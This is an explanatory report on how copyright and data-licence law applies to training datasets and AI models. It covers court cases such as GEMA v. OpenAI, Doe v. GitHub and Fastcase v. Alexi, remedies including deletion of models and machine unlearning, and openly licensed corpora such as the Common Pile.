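An exception for training may not cover later uses of the finished model. If the weights contain copies of the training data, a firm that publishes the weights is distributing those copies, and anyone who downloads the model makes more. In November 2025, British and German courts reached different answers on whether weights contain such copies, partly because they considered different evidence and legal questions.

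In GEMA v. OpenAI, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that its weights therefore contained copies of them. Nobody could identify which weights stored a particular song, but the court considered it enough that a machine could make the text perceptible again. It held that the text and data mining exceptions did not cover these copies, because those exceptions apply to preparation for training rather than to keeping whole works in the model. OpenAI has appealed.

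Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into Britain. Getty argued that the Stable Diffusion model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying photographs. The High Court disagreed because the model did not store or reproduce any of those photographs and so was not a copy of them. Getty has appealed on this point.

The two decisions are partly compatible. Both courts could accept that a model contains a copy of a song it has memorised, but not of photographs from which it has learned only general features. The Munich court had strong evidence of memorisation, while the London claim concerned how Stability had made the model. Their approaches would conflict more directly in a case about an image model that can reproduce particular photographs. The later Munich ruling against Suno also concerned memorised songs, so it does not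 show how German courts would treat a model when there is no strong evidence of memorisation.

The German approach helps a dataset's maker only with records that the model has memorised, which are usually a small part of the training data. The maker would have to present model outputs that closely match protected text from the dataset. A statistical test showing that the model was trained on the data would not be enough, because it does not show that a copy remains in the model.

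A share-alike claim requires more than a copy of the work in the model, because share-alike terms apply to adaptations and a model that contains a copy is not necessarily an adaptation. Similarly, a publisher who includes a CC BY-SA essay in an anthology has to keep that essay under its licence but does not have to license the other essays the same way. A court could hold that the licence still covers memorised text but does not extend to all of the model's weights.

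An early ruling in Kadrey v. Meta also counts against broad share-alike claims. In November 2023, Chhabria dismissed the authors' argument that the LLaMA models were themselves adaptations of their books, calling it "nonsensical" because he saw no way to regard the models as a recasting of any particular book. The authors had not shown that the models could output their text, so a case with strong evidence of memorisation might go differently. Even then, a few hundred copied passages would be weak grounds for treating billions of weights as an adaptation.

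A finding that the weights contain copies could matter more for non-commercial terms, which restrict the copying itself. A firm that ran a university's model in a paid service would then need permission or a copyright exception for any text the model had memorised from a CC BY-NC dataset.

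## Who can act on a breach, and what can a court order?

If no copyright exception covers a firm's use of a dataset, the firm may be liable, but only to somebody with a right to sue. That person's possible claims depend on whether the firm broke a condition, which limits the permission to copy, or a promise, which a user makes in return for the permission or alongside it.

### Conditions and promises

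Suppose a licence allows people to share a dataset "provided that" they keep the copyright notice. Keeping the notice is a condition, so someone who shares the dataset without it has no permission and infringes copyright, unless an exception applies. If the licence instead grants permission outright and the user separately agrees to send the maker a copy of any resulting paper, that agreement is a promise. A user who doesn't send the paper may still share the dataset, and the maker can sue only for breach of contract.

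A copyright claim is usually worth more to the dataset's maker than a contract claim. The maker can bring it against people who never agreed to the licence, and in the United States a court can award fixed sums without proof of loss.

In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the terms of an open-source licence were conditions rather than promises. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. A competitor, Matthew Katzer, used some of its files in a commercial product without including the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes. The trial judge treated the licence terms as promises and refused an injunction. The appeals court disagreed, mainly because the licence granted permission "provided that" users met the terms. It also said that authors who charge nothing can still have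 an economic interest to protect, since they may gain users, improvements and a reputation.

The trial judge again refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction in 2009 because he had not shown he was likely to suffer irreparable harm. The parties settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and stop using the files.

The Ninth Circuit added a second test in MDY v. Blizzard (2010), a case about a rule against using bots to play the online game World of Warcraft. It held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is a condition and the breach involves an act that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or distribution. Using a bot involved no such act, so a player who used one broke a contract but did not infringe copyright.

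The table applies both tests to terms from earlier examples, assuming the material is protected and no exception applies. A court might classify some of the terms differently.

| Term | Likely claim under American law |
|---|---|
| Non-commercial term in CC BY-NC 4.0 | Infringement: the licence grants no right to copy for commercial purposes |
| Credit under CC BY 4.0 | Infringement, if the firm shares the data without it |
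| Ban on military surveillance in Dolma's first licence | Probably breach of contract only, if the surveillance involves no new copy of the data |
| Duty to indemnify ImageNet's team | Breach of contract |
| OpenAI's ban on training competing models on its outputs | Breach of contract |

Jewitt and colleagues cite a similar ruling by the Court of Milan on BSD-4-Clause, an old permissive software licence that requires notices and a credit in advertising. The court held that a firm that did not comply lost the licence retroactively, so its commercial distribution was infringement. This is harsher than Creative Commons' version 4.0 licences, which end permission only from the time of the breach. Neither Jacobsen nor the Milan case involved training, so both are more useful against a firm that re-uploads a dataset without its notices than against one that trains on it in private.

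### Who has a claim?

Only the owner of a copyright, or someone with an exclusive licence, can sue for infringement in the United States. DRK Photo, a picture agency, lost its case against a publisher in the Ninth Circuit in 2017 because it had only a non-exclusive right to license the photographs. Likewise, the maker of a dataset collected from the web can sue only over its own contribution, such as the captions or a creative selection, and not over other people's pictures.

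Even for that contribution, it may be hard to tell who can sue. A university may own what its employees wrote, while freelance annotators may still own their labels unless they signed them over. The university would have to resolve this before suing.

The owners of the works inside the dataset can sue even a firm that followed every term of the dataset's licence, and the dataset's maker cannot waive their claims. They must show that the firm copied their work, which is difficult if the firm discloses nothing.

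A contract claim normally belongs to the parties to the contract, so Princeton and Stanford could probably bring one only against people who accepted ImageNet's terms.

American contract law also lets some outsiders sue if the parties meant the contract to benefit them. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, used this argument against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy sued as a buyer of Vizio televisions, without relying on any copyright of its own. The televisions contained software under the GPL, which entitles people who receive the software to its source code. In December 2023, a California judge refused to reject the claim before trial.

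Someone who receives an adapted CC BY-SA dataset under closed terms might try the same argument, because share-alike terms exist partly to let recipients reuse what they receive. That case would be harder, because the GPL entitles recipients to source code, which a court can order a company to hand over, and CC BY-SA includes no comparable entitlement. A non-commercial term has no obvious beneficiary other than the licensor.

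### When copyright law displaces a contract claim

In the United States, state law governs contracts and federal law governs copyright. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if the claim concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and enforces a right equivalent to copyright. A claim for breach of a promise to pay for data normally survives, because copyright law alone imposes no duty to pay. A claim based only on a promise not to copy is much closer to a copyright claim, so it is more likely to be displaced.

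Appeals courts disagree about such promises, and two of their main cases involve collections of data. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a company sold consumers a low-priced CD-ROM database of telephone listings under a licence that limited it to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought it and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, even though it assumed copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract affects only the people who make it, whereas a copyright works against everyone.

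The Second Circuit took a narrower view of contracts in ML Genius v. Google (2022). Genius published song lyrics it did not own on a website whose terms prohibited commercial copying. It had hidden a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in the lyrics, and the pattern appeared in Google's search results. The court still held that copyright law displaced Genius's contract claim, because Genius was in substance trying to stop copying. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

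So a dataset's maker who relies on a non-commercial contract term may do better in a Chicago court than in a New York one. The outcome is most uncertain for makers who don't own the material they distribute, because they can't bring a copyright claim instead. Owners can lose a contract claim too. After the appeals court classified Jacobsen's terms as conditions, the trial judge dismissed his contract claim as displaced by copyright law, which left him with his copyright claim.

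European law allows broader contractual restrictions. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the operator of a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right could restrict its use by contract, subject to national law.

### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022, anonymous programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI over two code-writing tools, Copilot and Codex. Their case relied on eleven common open-source licences, including MIT, Apache-2.0 and the GPL, all of which require users to keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) recounts the allegation that Copilot's developers had trained it on "all available public GitHub repositories". The complaint gave examples in which Copilot reproduced the plaintiffs' code almost word for word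 without any of the notices.

The programmers sued mainly under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits intentionally removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice, and knowingly distributing copies from which someone has removed it. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the removal or distribution would help or conceal infringement. The programmers did not sue for copyright infringement itself, so they did not have to register their code, and fair use did not become the main issue.

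Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the other claims in May 2023. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, these included fraud, interference with contracts and false designation of origin. He later held that copyright law displaced several state-law claims, but let the claim for breach of the open-source licences continue.

He also dismissed the section 1202(b) claim because the plaintiffs had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. Sinatra (2024), in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, reports that in September 2024, before the rest of the case was over, the judge sent the Ninth Circuit the question of whether the copies must be identical.

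The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. It found that the programmers had standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But it held that Copilot does not "remove or alter" notices when it produces code, because the output is a new work that never contained them.

This reasoning is easier to accept for code that only resembles an original than for the near-verbatim examples in the complaint. Someone who retypes a program without its copyright notice also creates a file that never contained one, but many people would say they left the notice out on purpose. The ruling may therefore do little to protect attribution when a model reproduces a dataset record, unless the author can also claim infringement. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic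 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomes the ruling as stopping a narrow provision from becoming a new source of liability.

The programmers also argued that the companies removed notices while preparing the training data. The judges declined to consider this argument because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not made it clear enough that they wanted to pursue a theory about inputs.

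Two contract claims remain in the trial court. One concerns the open-source licences, and the other alleges that GitHub broke its own policies by selling licensed code. The Ninth Circuit called attribution one of the "most common conditions" in these licences, but only when describing the background. That label could also hurt the programmers, because if attribution is a condition, the natural claim is infringement, which they did not bring. The companies could then argue again that copyright law displaces the contract claim, as it did in Jacobsen's case.

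### Notices removed before training

The argument about inputs has had more success in New York. The news site Raw Story sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that the company had removed titles, authors' names and other copyright information from thousands of articles before training ChatGPT on them. A trial judge dismissed the case that November for lack of standing, but the Second Circuit revived it on 4 December 2026 (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

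According to Raw Story (2026), the court accepted that the alleged method of extracting an article's text from its page involved unauthorised copying, which courts have traditionally recognised as a harm. Raw Story may now amend its complaint. The ruling settles only whether Raw Story can bring the claim, so OpenAI can still argue that it removed nothing intentionally, or that it had no reason to think the removal would conceal infringement.

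The two appeals courts have not contradicted each other, because the Ninth Circuit ruled on notices missing from outputs and Raw Story's case is about notices missing from training data. In December 2025, another New York judge let a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis proceed against OpenAI (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). Such claims can still fail early. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta removed copyright information from art used for training. The artist may try again.

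If courts accept the input theory, it could affect ordinary data cleaning. Developers often strip headers and footers from web pages, and the opening comments in code files may contain the only statement of the author's terms. A firm whose own script deletes those comments is more exposed than one that downloads a dataset with the comments already deleted. The second firm could still face a claim if it passed the data on knowing they had been removed.

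Plaintiffs favour section 1202 because of the potential damages. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, and most courts do not require the plaintiff to have registered the work. For 1,000 articles with one violation each, the minimum would be $2.5 million.

### Fastcase v. Alexi

Fastcase v. Alexi tests what "research" and "commercial" mean in a data licence when the licensee builds an AI product. Fastcase compiles American court opinions into a legal research database. In December 2021 it licensed data to Alexi, a Toronto company that sold legal memos to lawyers, and agreed to send daily updates. Fastcase sued in Washington in November 2025, alleging breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets and trademark infringement.

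The agreement defined its purpose as "internal research purposes". Proskauer (2025) quotes another sentence that ruled out using the data "for commercial purposes" or to compete with Fastcase. A separate clause barred Alexi from publishing, copying or distributing the data. At the time, Alexi used software to find relevant passages, and its lawyers reviewed the memos. It later launched a chat service that answers customers' legal questions directly and links to the full text of cases.

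The table summarises the two sides' arguments, as described in LawNext's *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026).

| Disputed point | Fastcase | Alexi |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Customers now direct the research through a chat service | Only Alexi's own software queries the data, inside Alexi's systems |
| Commercial purposes | Alexi uses the data to run a paid subscription product | Fastcase knew from the start that Alexi sold its memos |
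| Competition | Alexi markets its product as legal research software | Alexi sells written analysis, not a searchable database |
| Copying and publishing | Alexi stored millions of cases and showed customers their full text | The data feed required storage, and a Fastcase executive allowed the display |

Alexi has the better argument on the word "commercial", because a licence that lets a company prepare memos for sale cannot sensibly forbid every use in a paid product. Fastcase seems to have the better argument on the display of whole opinions, since a customer who reads them through Alexi has less need for Fastcase's database. Alexi could still win that point if an executive did give permission.

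Alexi's agreement with Fastcase gave any company that bought Alexi an option to purchase Fastcase's entire archive of cases. Alexi also argues that Fastcase sued because this option became inconvenient when the legal software company Clio agreed to buy Fastcase's parent for about $1 billion. Fastcase replies that its motive is irrelevant if Alexi broke the contract.

Fastcase ended the agreement after sending a breach letter and waiting 30 days, the period the contract gave Alexi to correct a material breach. According to LawNext, Alexi objects that the letter was too vague to count because it did not mention the chat service or the display of cases. Proskauer reports that in December 2025 Judge Richard Leon refused to restore Alexi's access to the data as an emergency measure, finding Alexi's alleged harm "too speculative". He scheduled a hearing on the contract claims for 8 July 2026, and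 no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

Of the disputes covered here, this one comes closest to a ruling on a commercial AI product built with data under a non-commercial term. Such a ruling would still be an imperfect guide to public datasets. Fastcase and Alexi negotiated their terms and worked together for almost four years, so a judge can consider what each side knew. Someone who downloads a research-only dataset has no such history with its maker, so a court would have to rely mostly on the text of the licence. The case is also unlikely to show when breaking a non-commercial term infringes copyright, because the court opinions are in the public domain.

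### wikiHow v. OpenAI

The how-to website wikiHow has long offered the text of its articles under CC BY-NC-SA 3.0, which forbids commercial use. In August 2026 it sued OpenAI in New York after licence talks failed, according to Esfandiari (2026), *WikiHow Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT’s Use of Its How-To Library*. The case looks like a chance for a court to apply a standard non-commercial term to a commercial model.

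*wikiHow sues OpenAI for copyright infringement* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists four claims: infringement through training inputs, infringement through answers to users, liability for other people's infringement, and removal of copyright information. None is for breach of a licence or contract. Leaving out a contract claim makes sense in New York, where the Genius ruling would put one based on copying at risk. wikiHow also doesn't need one, because a commercial user of CC BY-NC-SA text has no licence to rely on and has to defend the copying in some other way.

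The judge may therefore never have to interpret the non-commercial term. The term will not matter if OpenAI wins on fair use, and if OpenAI loses, the court may find infringement without deciding exactly what counts as non-commercial use. The same could happen in many disputes over non-commercial datasets. OpenAI may also question who owns the articles, since volunteers wrote many of them and wikiHow can sue only over text that it owns or has exclusive rights to.

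### Damages and registration

Under US law, a copyright owner can claim either their actual loss plus any of the firm's profits that come from the infringement, or statutory damages. A court sets statutory damages at between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the firm infringed wilfully. They suit makers of free datasets, who may struggle to prove a loss, but an owner's eligibility depends on when they registered the work with the US Copyright Office.

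| Registration | Can the owner sue? | Statutory damages and lawyers' fees? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication | Yes | Yes |
| Later, but before suing | Yes | No |
| None | Only for most foreign works | No |

Few people who create web pages, photographs or research datasets register their copyright. Registration rules can therefore exclude most of the people whose work a firm copied, as they did in the Bartz settlement, which covered only books with timely registrations.

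The number of works also matters, because the law treats a compilation as one work. A firm may therefore face a larger risk from the owners of the items in a dataset than from the dataset's maker. Suppose a firm copies a dataset of 10,000 photographs with captions written by the dataset's maker. If the maker registered the captions in time, it would probably get a single award of at most $150,000. If every photograph had a different owner with a timely registration, the minimum total would be 10,000 × $750, or $7.5 million.

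Without statutory damages, courts usually base damages on the fee that the owner could reasonably have charged. An owner who sells commercial licences can use their price as evidence, but one who has never charged anyone has less evidence of what a reasonable fee would be. In a 2014 case in Cologne, for example, the public broadcaster Deutschlandradio had used a photographer's CC BY-NC picture on its website and cropped out the credit. The appeal court prohibited the use but awarded no licence fee, because it did not consider the use commercial and the photographer offered such uses free. A company that trained a paid product on the picture would have a weaker argument against paying a fee than Deutschlandradio did, since the photographer had never offered that use free.

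European courts have awarded substantial sums for breaches of free licences. In 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay more than €500,000 for breaching the GPL in software for a government website. The software's developer, Entr'Ouvert, also sold commercial licences, which made its loss easier to calculate.

### Injunctions and the end of a licence

A court can also issue an injunction ordering a firm to stop. American judges have not granted injunctions automatically since the Supreme Court's 2006 ruling in a patent case, eBay v. MercExchange. The owner has to show harm that money cannot repair, and the judge weighs the hardship to both sides and the public interest. A price list can therefore help a dataset's maker prove damages while weakening its case for an injunction. A university that refuses all commercial use on principle may have a stronger case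 for an injunction but more difficulty proving damages.

A licensor may not need a court to end the licence. A breach of a version 4.0 Creative Commons licence ends it automatically, though it resumes if the user fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a firm publishes a cleaned CC BY dataset without credit on 1 March, notices the mistake on 1 June and adds the credit on 20 June. Its permission resumes on 20 June, but the licensor can still seek compensation for the uncredited use from 1 March until then. If the firm waits until August to add the credit, it needs the licensor's express agreement to regain permission.

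Version 4.0 introduced the cure period. Under version 3.0, which still covers many older datasets, a user who corrects a mistake does not automatically regain the licence. In Alexi's contract, the cure period ran from written notice of the breach. Under CC BY 4.0 it can start earlier, so a firm may use up its 30 days before the maker has complained.

Once a licence ends, the firm can no longer rely on it to copy or share the dataset, but it may still be able to run a model it has already trained. To stop that, the dataset's maker would need a court order covering the model itself.

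### Can a court order a firm to delete a model?

The US Copyright Act allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. If a model's weights contain a copy of a protected work, the copyright owner could ask for the weights to be destroyed. If the weights contain no copy, as the English High Court found in Getty's case against Stability AI, the argument is much weaker. A judge might also think it disproportionate to destroy a model trained on thousands of datasets because of one, especially if a filter could block the offending outputs.

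Fastcase does not have a copyright claim against Alexi but is asking for deletion. LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*, citing Reuters, reports that Fastcase wants trained data and model weights destroyed, and that it also wants damages and the profits Alexi made.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has made companies delete models in privacy cases. In 2021 it alleged that Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs, had misled users about facial recognition and had trained on some of their pictures. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

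These orders show that deletion is a practical remedy, but they don't give dataset makers a right to it. Both companies agreed to settle, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion. The FTC acted on deception and children's privacy, not licences. Private parties cannot enforce the FTC Act, so a dataset maker could at most complain to the agency, perhaps if a firm had falsely told customers that it trained only on licensed data.

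The size of a model affects how much its developer would lose if it were deleted. A small facial recognition model may take days to replace, while a large language model may have cost many millions of dollars to train and have other products built on it. The potential loss of a large model gives a dataset maker with a credible claim for deletion a strong position in settlement talks, and gives a judge a reason to prefer damages.

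### Removing one dataset from a trained model

A firm facing an order to delete its model might offer to remove the dataset's influence and keep the rest of the model, which is called machine unlearning. The sure method is to retrain from scratch without the dataset, but for a large model that may cost nearly as much as the original training.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper version in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data into S parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This works well for a single person's photograph but badly for a whole dataset. If the developer has spread k records at random over the shards, the expected number of models to retrain is

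S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ).

With 20 shards, the developer would have to retrain one shard to remove one record, but about 19.9 on average to remove 100 records, which is almost everything. Keeping each dataset in its own shard avoids the problem, but the developer has to plan for it before training, and splitting the data can make the model less accurate.

Approximate methods adjust the finished weights instead. A common one trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly while trying to preserve its other abilities. The model may then stop reproducing a passage even though traces of it remain. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested this by storing the weights of supposedly cleaned models less precisely, a routine way to make models smaller. With methods designed to preserve usefulness, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant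 to forget before this change, and 83% after it.

Proving that unlearning worked is even harder. The ideal comparison is a model trained in the same way without the dataset, which the firm wants to avoid making. Membership tests cannot replace this comparison, because they often fail to detect data that is in the model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) shows that training runs with and without a given record can lead to the same weights. The weights alone therefore cannot prove that a developer has removed the record, so an auditor needs to check the training process.

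A court would therefore probably need saved training records and an independent expert to verify a claim of unlearning. Unlearning would not excuse the original copying, but it might persuade a judge that deleting the whole model is unnecessary, particularly if the copyright owner's main concern is that the model reproduces protected text.

### What firms that use the model risk

The risk from relying on a wrong licence label depends on how the firm uses the model. Jewitt and colleagues warn that an owner could appear at any time and force takedowns, new licence terms or payments on every application that relied on such a label. That is possible, but the warning overstates the risk for many applications.

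A firm that sends prompts to a developer's server does not copy the weights, so its main risk is that the service may disappear or change after an injunction. It could also infringe by publishing an output that reproduces protected text. A firm that downloads the weights makes its own copy and could be liable if they contain protected material, even if it trusted the label. Developers that sell access to businesses often promise to cover some copyright claims, but weights released under the MIT and Apache-2.0 licences come without any warranty.

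American injunctions bind only the parties, their agents and people who knowingly act with them, so an order to delete the developer's model would not automatically cover every copy. An unrelated firm that had downloaded the weights earlier could keep running them until the owner sued it too. In the meantime, the firm might get no updates, and its customers might ask whether the product was lawful.

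Under US law, a copyright owner has three years to sue, but each new infringing copy starts a new period. A firm that keeps copying the weights to new servers could therefore face a claim long after the training ended.

Jewitt and colleagues cite Terraform, a program for managing cloud computers, as an example of this kind of disruption. When its owner adopted a more restrictive licence, more than 140 companies moved to an independent version, OpenTofu, within six weeks. They could because the earlier code remained available under its original open licence. A firm whose model relies on data that nobody had the right to license would have no earlier licence to return to.

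Lawsuits may expose such problems more often. In *What Recent Dataset Suits Signal For AI Training Litigation*, Leshchenko (2026) sees plaintiffs turning from general arguments about AI to questions about where a training dataset came from and which records can prove the rights to it. A firm that only uses the model may have none of those records and would have to get them from the developer.

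## What can developers do to stay within the licences?

A developer can save proof of its rights in a dataset on the day of the download, because a year later the maker may have changed the terms or closed the site. A good procedure therefore starts before the download and continues after the product ships. The procedure below is based on the licence terms and disputes described so far.

| Step | What the developer does | Effect |
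|---|---|---|
| State the uses | Writes down whether it will train, sell access, publish weights or pass on the data | Shows care; the later decisions depend on it |
| Find the terms | Traces the maker's own terms and those of the main sources | Reduces legal risk if the developer acts on the findings |
| Save the terms | Keeps a dated copy of the licence page, the web address and the dataset's version | Helps to prove a permission but does not create one |
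| Decide on each use | Approves or refuses training, release of weights and redistribution separately | Reduces legal risk the most |
| Keep notices | Stores licence texts and credits with the data and ships them with any copy | Reduces legal risk when sharing data; otherwise shows care |
| Record refusals | Notes which datasets or records it rejected, and why | Shows care |
| Recheck | Reviews the terms before each release and whenever the terms or the use change | Reduces legal risk, mainly for custom terms and new uses |

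A Creative Commons licence still applies if the publisher later changes the terms, but a firm may have to prove which licence applied when it downloaded the dataset. A copy of the licence page in a public web archive is better evidence than the firm's own screenshot, which the firm could have edited. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show which version of the dataset the firm had.

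A single "approved" tag on a dataset doesn't show which uses are approved. For example, a firm might approve a CC BY-SA dataset for private training but not for training a model whose weights it will release under another licence.

*ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a small Turkish language model, has a useful format for recording data licences. Its table lists each data source with its licence and role, so readers can tell training data from data used only for testing. But several entries are web collections under ODC-By, an Open Data Commons licence that requires credit. *The Common Pile v0.1* points out that ODC-By covers the collection and not the individual documents in it. A second column for the documents' own licences would show what the ODC-By entry leaves out.

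*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports a wrong licence label in the training data for a Tamil model. The page for a Tamil version of Alpaca lists the licence as GPL-3.0, although Stanford released the original under CC BY-NC 4.0. The developers released their model under Apache-2.0 so that anyone could use it, including commercially. They argue that a trained model is neither a copy nor an adaptation of its dataset, but acknowledge that the law has not settled this. Their argument covers releasing the weights but not copying the dataset during training, which the non-commercial term also restricts if the purpose was commercial.

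Jewitt and colleagues recommend relying on licence files rather than metadata for notices. A developer can copy every file named LICENSE, NOTICE or COPYRIGHT into whatever it ships. If the dataset's maker supplied only a licence tag, the developer can ask for the missing text and keep the reply.

A record of the datasets a firm has rejected can also hurt it. American courts can award much higher damages for wilful infringement, and if engineers use a dataset after a lawyer has rejected it in writing, the lawyer's note would be strong evidence of wilfulness. The firm should therefore remove rejected data from the storage its training programs read.

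### A clinical model in two versions

In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) made separate decisions about training and release. Li fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly available language model with four billion weights, to read a clinical trial report and answer whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference.

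The training articles came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers that keep their own licences. A script checked each article's licence statement and accepted only articles that were under CC BY or CC0 or in the public domain. If parts of a statement disagreed, the script applied the strictest one. Of the 2,657 training articles, 1,431 (54%) passed.

Li fine-tuned one version on all the articles and another on the accepted ones. Li found no settled answer on whether weights trained on the restricted articles may carry an open licence, so the first version remains private. The second is public under Apache-2.0, with a notice file that credits each of the 1,610 accepted articles used for training or validation.

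On 1,218 test questions, the private model answered 94.1% correctly and the released model 92.7%, a difference of about 17 questions. The released model also takes longer extracts, so a fairer comparison uses two models with the same settings. In that comparison, training only on the accepted articles lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.1). Some or all of that loss may come from having fewer articles rather than from the kind Li removed. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general model that Li did not fine-tune, scored 87.5% on the same extracts.

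Li discloses two gaps in the filtering. The program that selects passages uses word counts from all 2,657 articles, and the released model started from an earlier one whose training abstracts Li had not checked individually. A larger gap is that Qwen3's developers have not published its original training text, so the licence check covers only the fine-tuning articles, a tiny part of what the model learned from.

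### The Common Pile and what it costs in performance

To close that gap, a developer has to train a model from scratch on text with known terms. Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues released the Common Pile in June 2025 to test whether such a model could perform well. The collection has about 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, parliamentary debates, public-domain books and code.

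The team accepted works in the public domain and works under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. Such licences include CC BY, CC BY-SA and MIT, but not those with non-commercial or no-derivatives terms. The team also left out text generated by language models, because nobody has established which licence such text can carry if the model was trained on unlicensed work.

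Code from The Stack v2 makes up 63% of the raw collection. After the team removed duplicates, poor-quality text and most of the code, 1.8 terabytes remained. The team used this text to train two models with seven billion weights each, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. One pass would not have supplied enough tokens, so the team repeated many sources six times for the smaller run and some up to 16 times for the larger one.

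The next table compares the Comma models with models of about the same size trained on unlicensed text. The first score is the average across eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The second leaves out the two coding tests.

| Model | Training tokens | All eleven tests | Without coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
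| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma's lead over the other one-trillion-token models in the table comes from the two coding tests. On the other nine, it trails them by about one point. The Common Pile team reports that Comma v0.1-1T beat its rivals on more than half of the tests, but that count leaves out StableLM and OpenLLaMA. With them included, Comma was best on five of the eleven.

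To isolate the effect of the text, the team ran a smaller experiment, training identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on the Common Pile had a reported average score of 40.8, compared with 37.6 for Common Corpus, the best of the earlier openly licensed collections, and 43.7 for FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages. The Common Pile and FineWeb models were about equal on academic knowledge. FineWeb's largest lead was on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, where it scored 48.2 to the Common Pile's 39.9. The team cites research finding that HellaSwag scores depend most on text such as personal blogs, hobby pages and tutorials, of which the Common Pile has little.

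The larger drawback of using only openly licensed data is that there is less of it. Qwen3 8B had 36 times as many training tokens as the smaller Comma model, and current commercial models are far ahead of both. Hanmongkolchai (2025), in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*, tested Comma v0.1-1T on 105 code-editing problems. It succeeded in 9.1% of attempts, compared with 57.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comma was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained to follow instructions. When Gemini first wrote step-by-step comments into the code, Comma's rate rose to 21.2%. A firm could fine-tune such a model for a narrow task, but in 2026 the firm could not sell it as a competitive general assistant.

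### Newer corpora and stricter rules

Openly licensed data can still come with conditions, such as share-alike terms. *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, the Dutch collection, is stricter than the Common Pile because it leaves out all share-alike data, even Wikipedia. Its makers treat a model as a possible adaptation of its training data. If they are right, Comma's weights might have to carry share-alike terms, because about 22% of its training mix came from Wikipedia, Wikipedia's sister projects and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange.

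The Dutch corpus has about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of code and 48 billion of other languages, mainly German. Its makers used a new tool, C5, to look for Creative Commons licences in the structure of web pages. In seven Common Crawl archives, C5 found 149 billion tokens in eight languages, of which 2.8 billion were Dutch. For the final corpus, the team kept only pages under CC BY, CC0 or a public-domain mark, with the licence in the header or footer, and checked the largest sites by hand. That left 37 million Dutch words. The drop does not measure how many licence marks were wrong, because most of it came from leaving out the other seven languages, and the team also removed share-alike pages and smaller sites.

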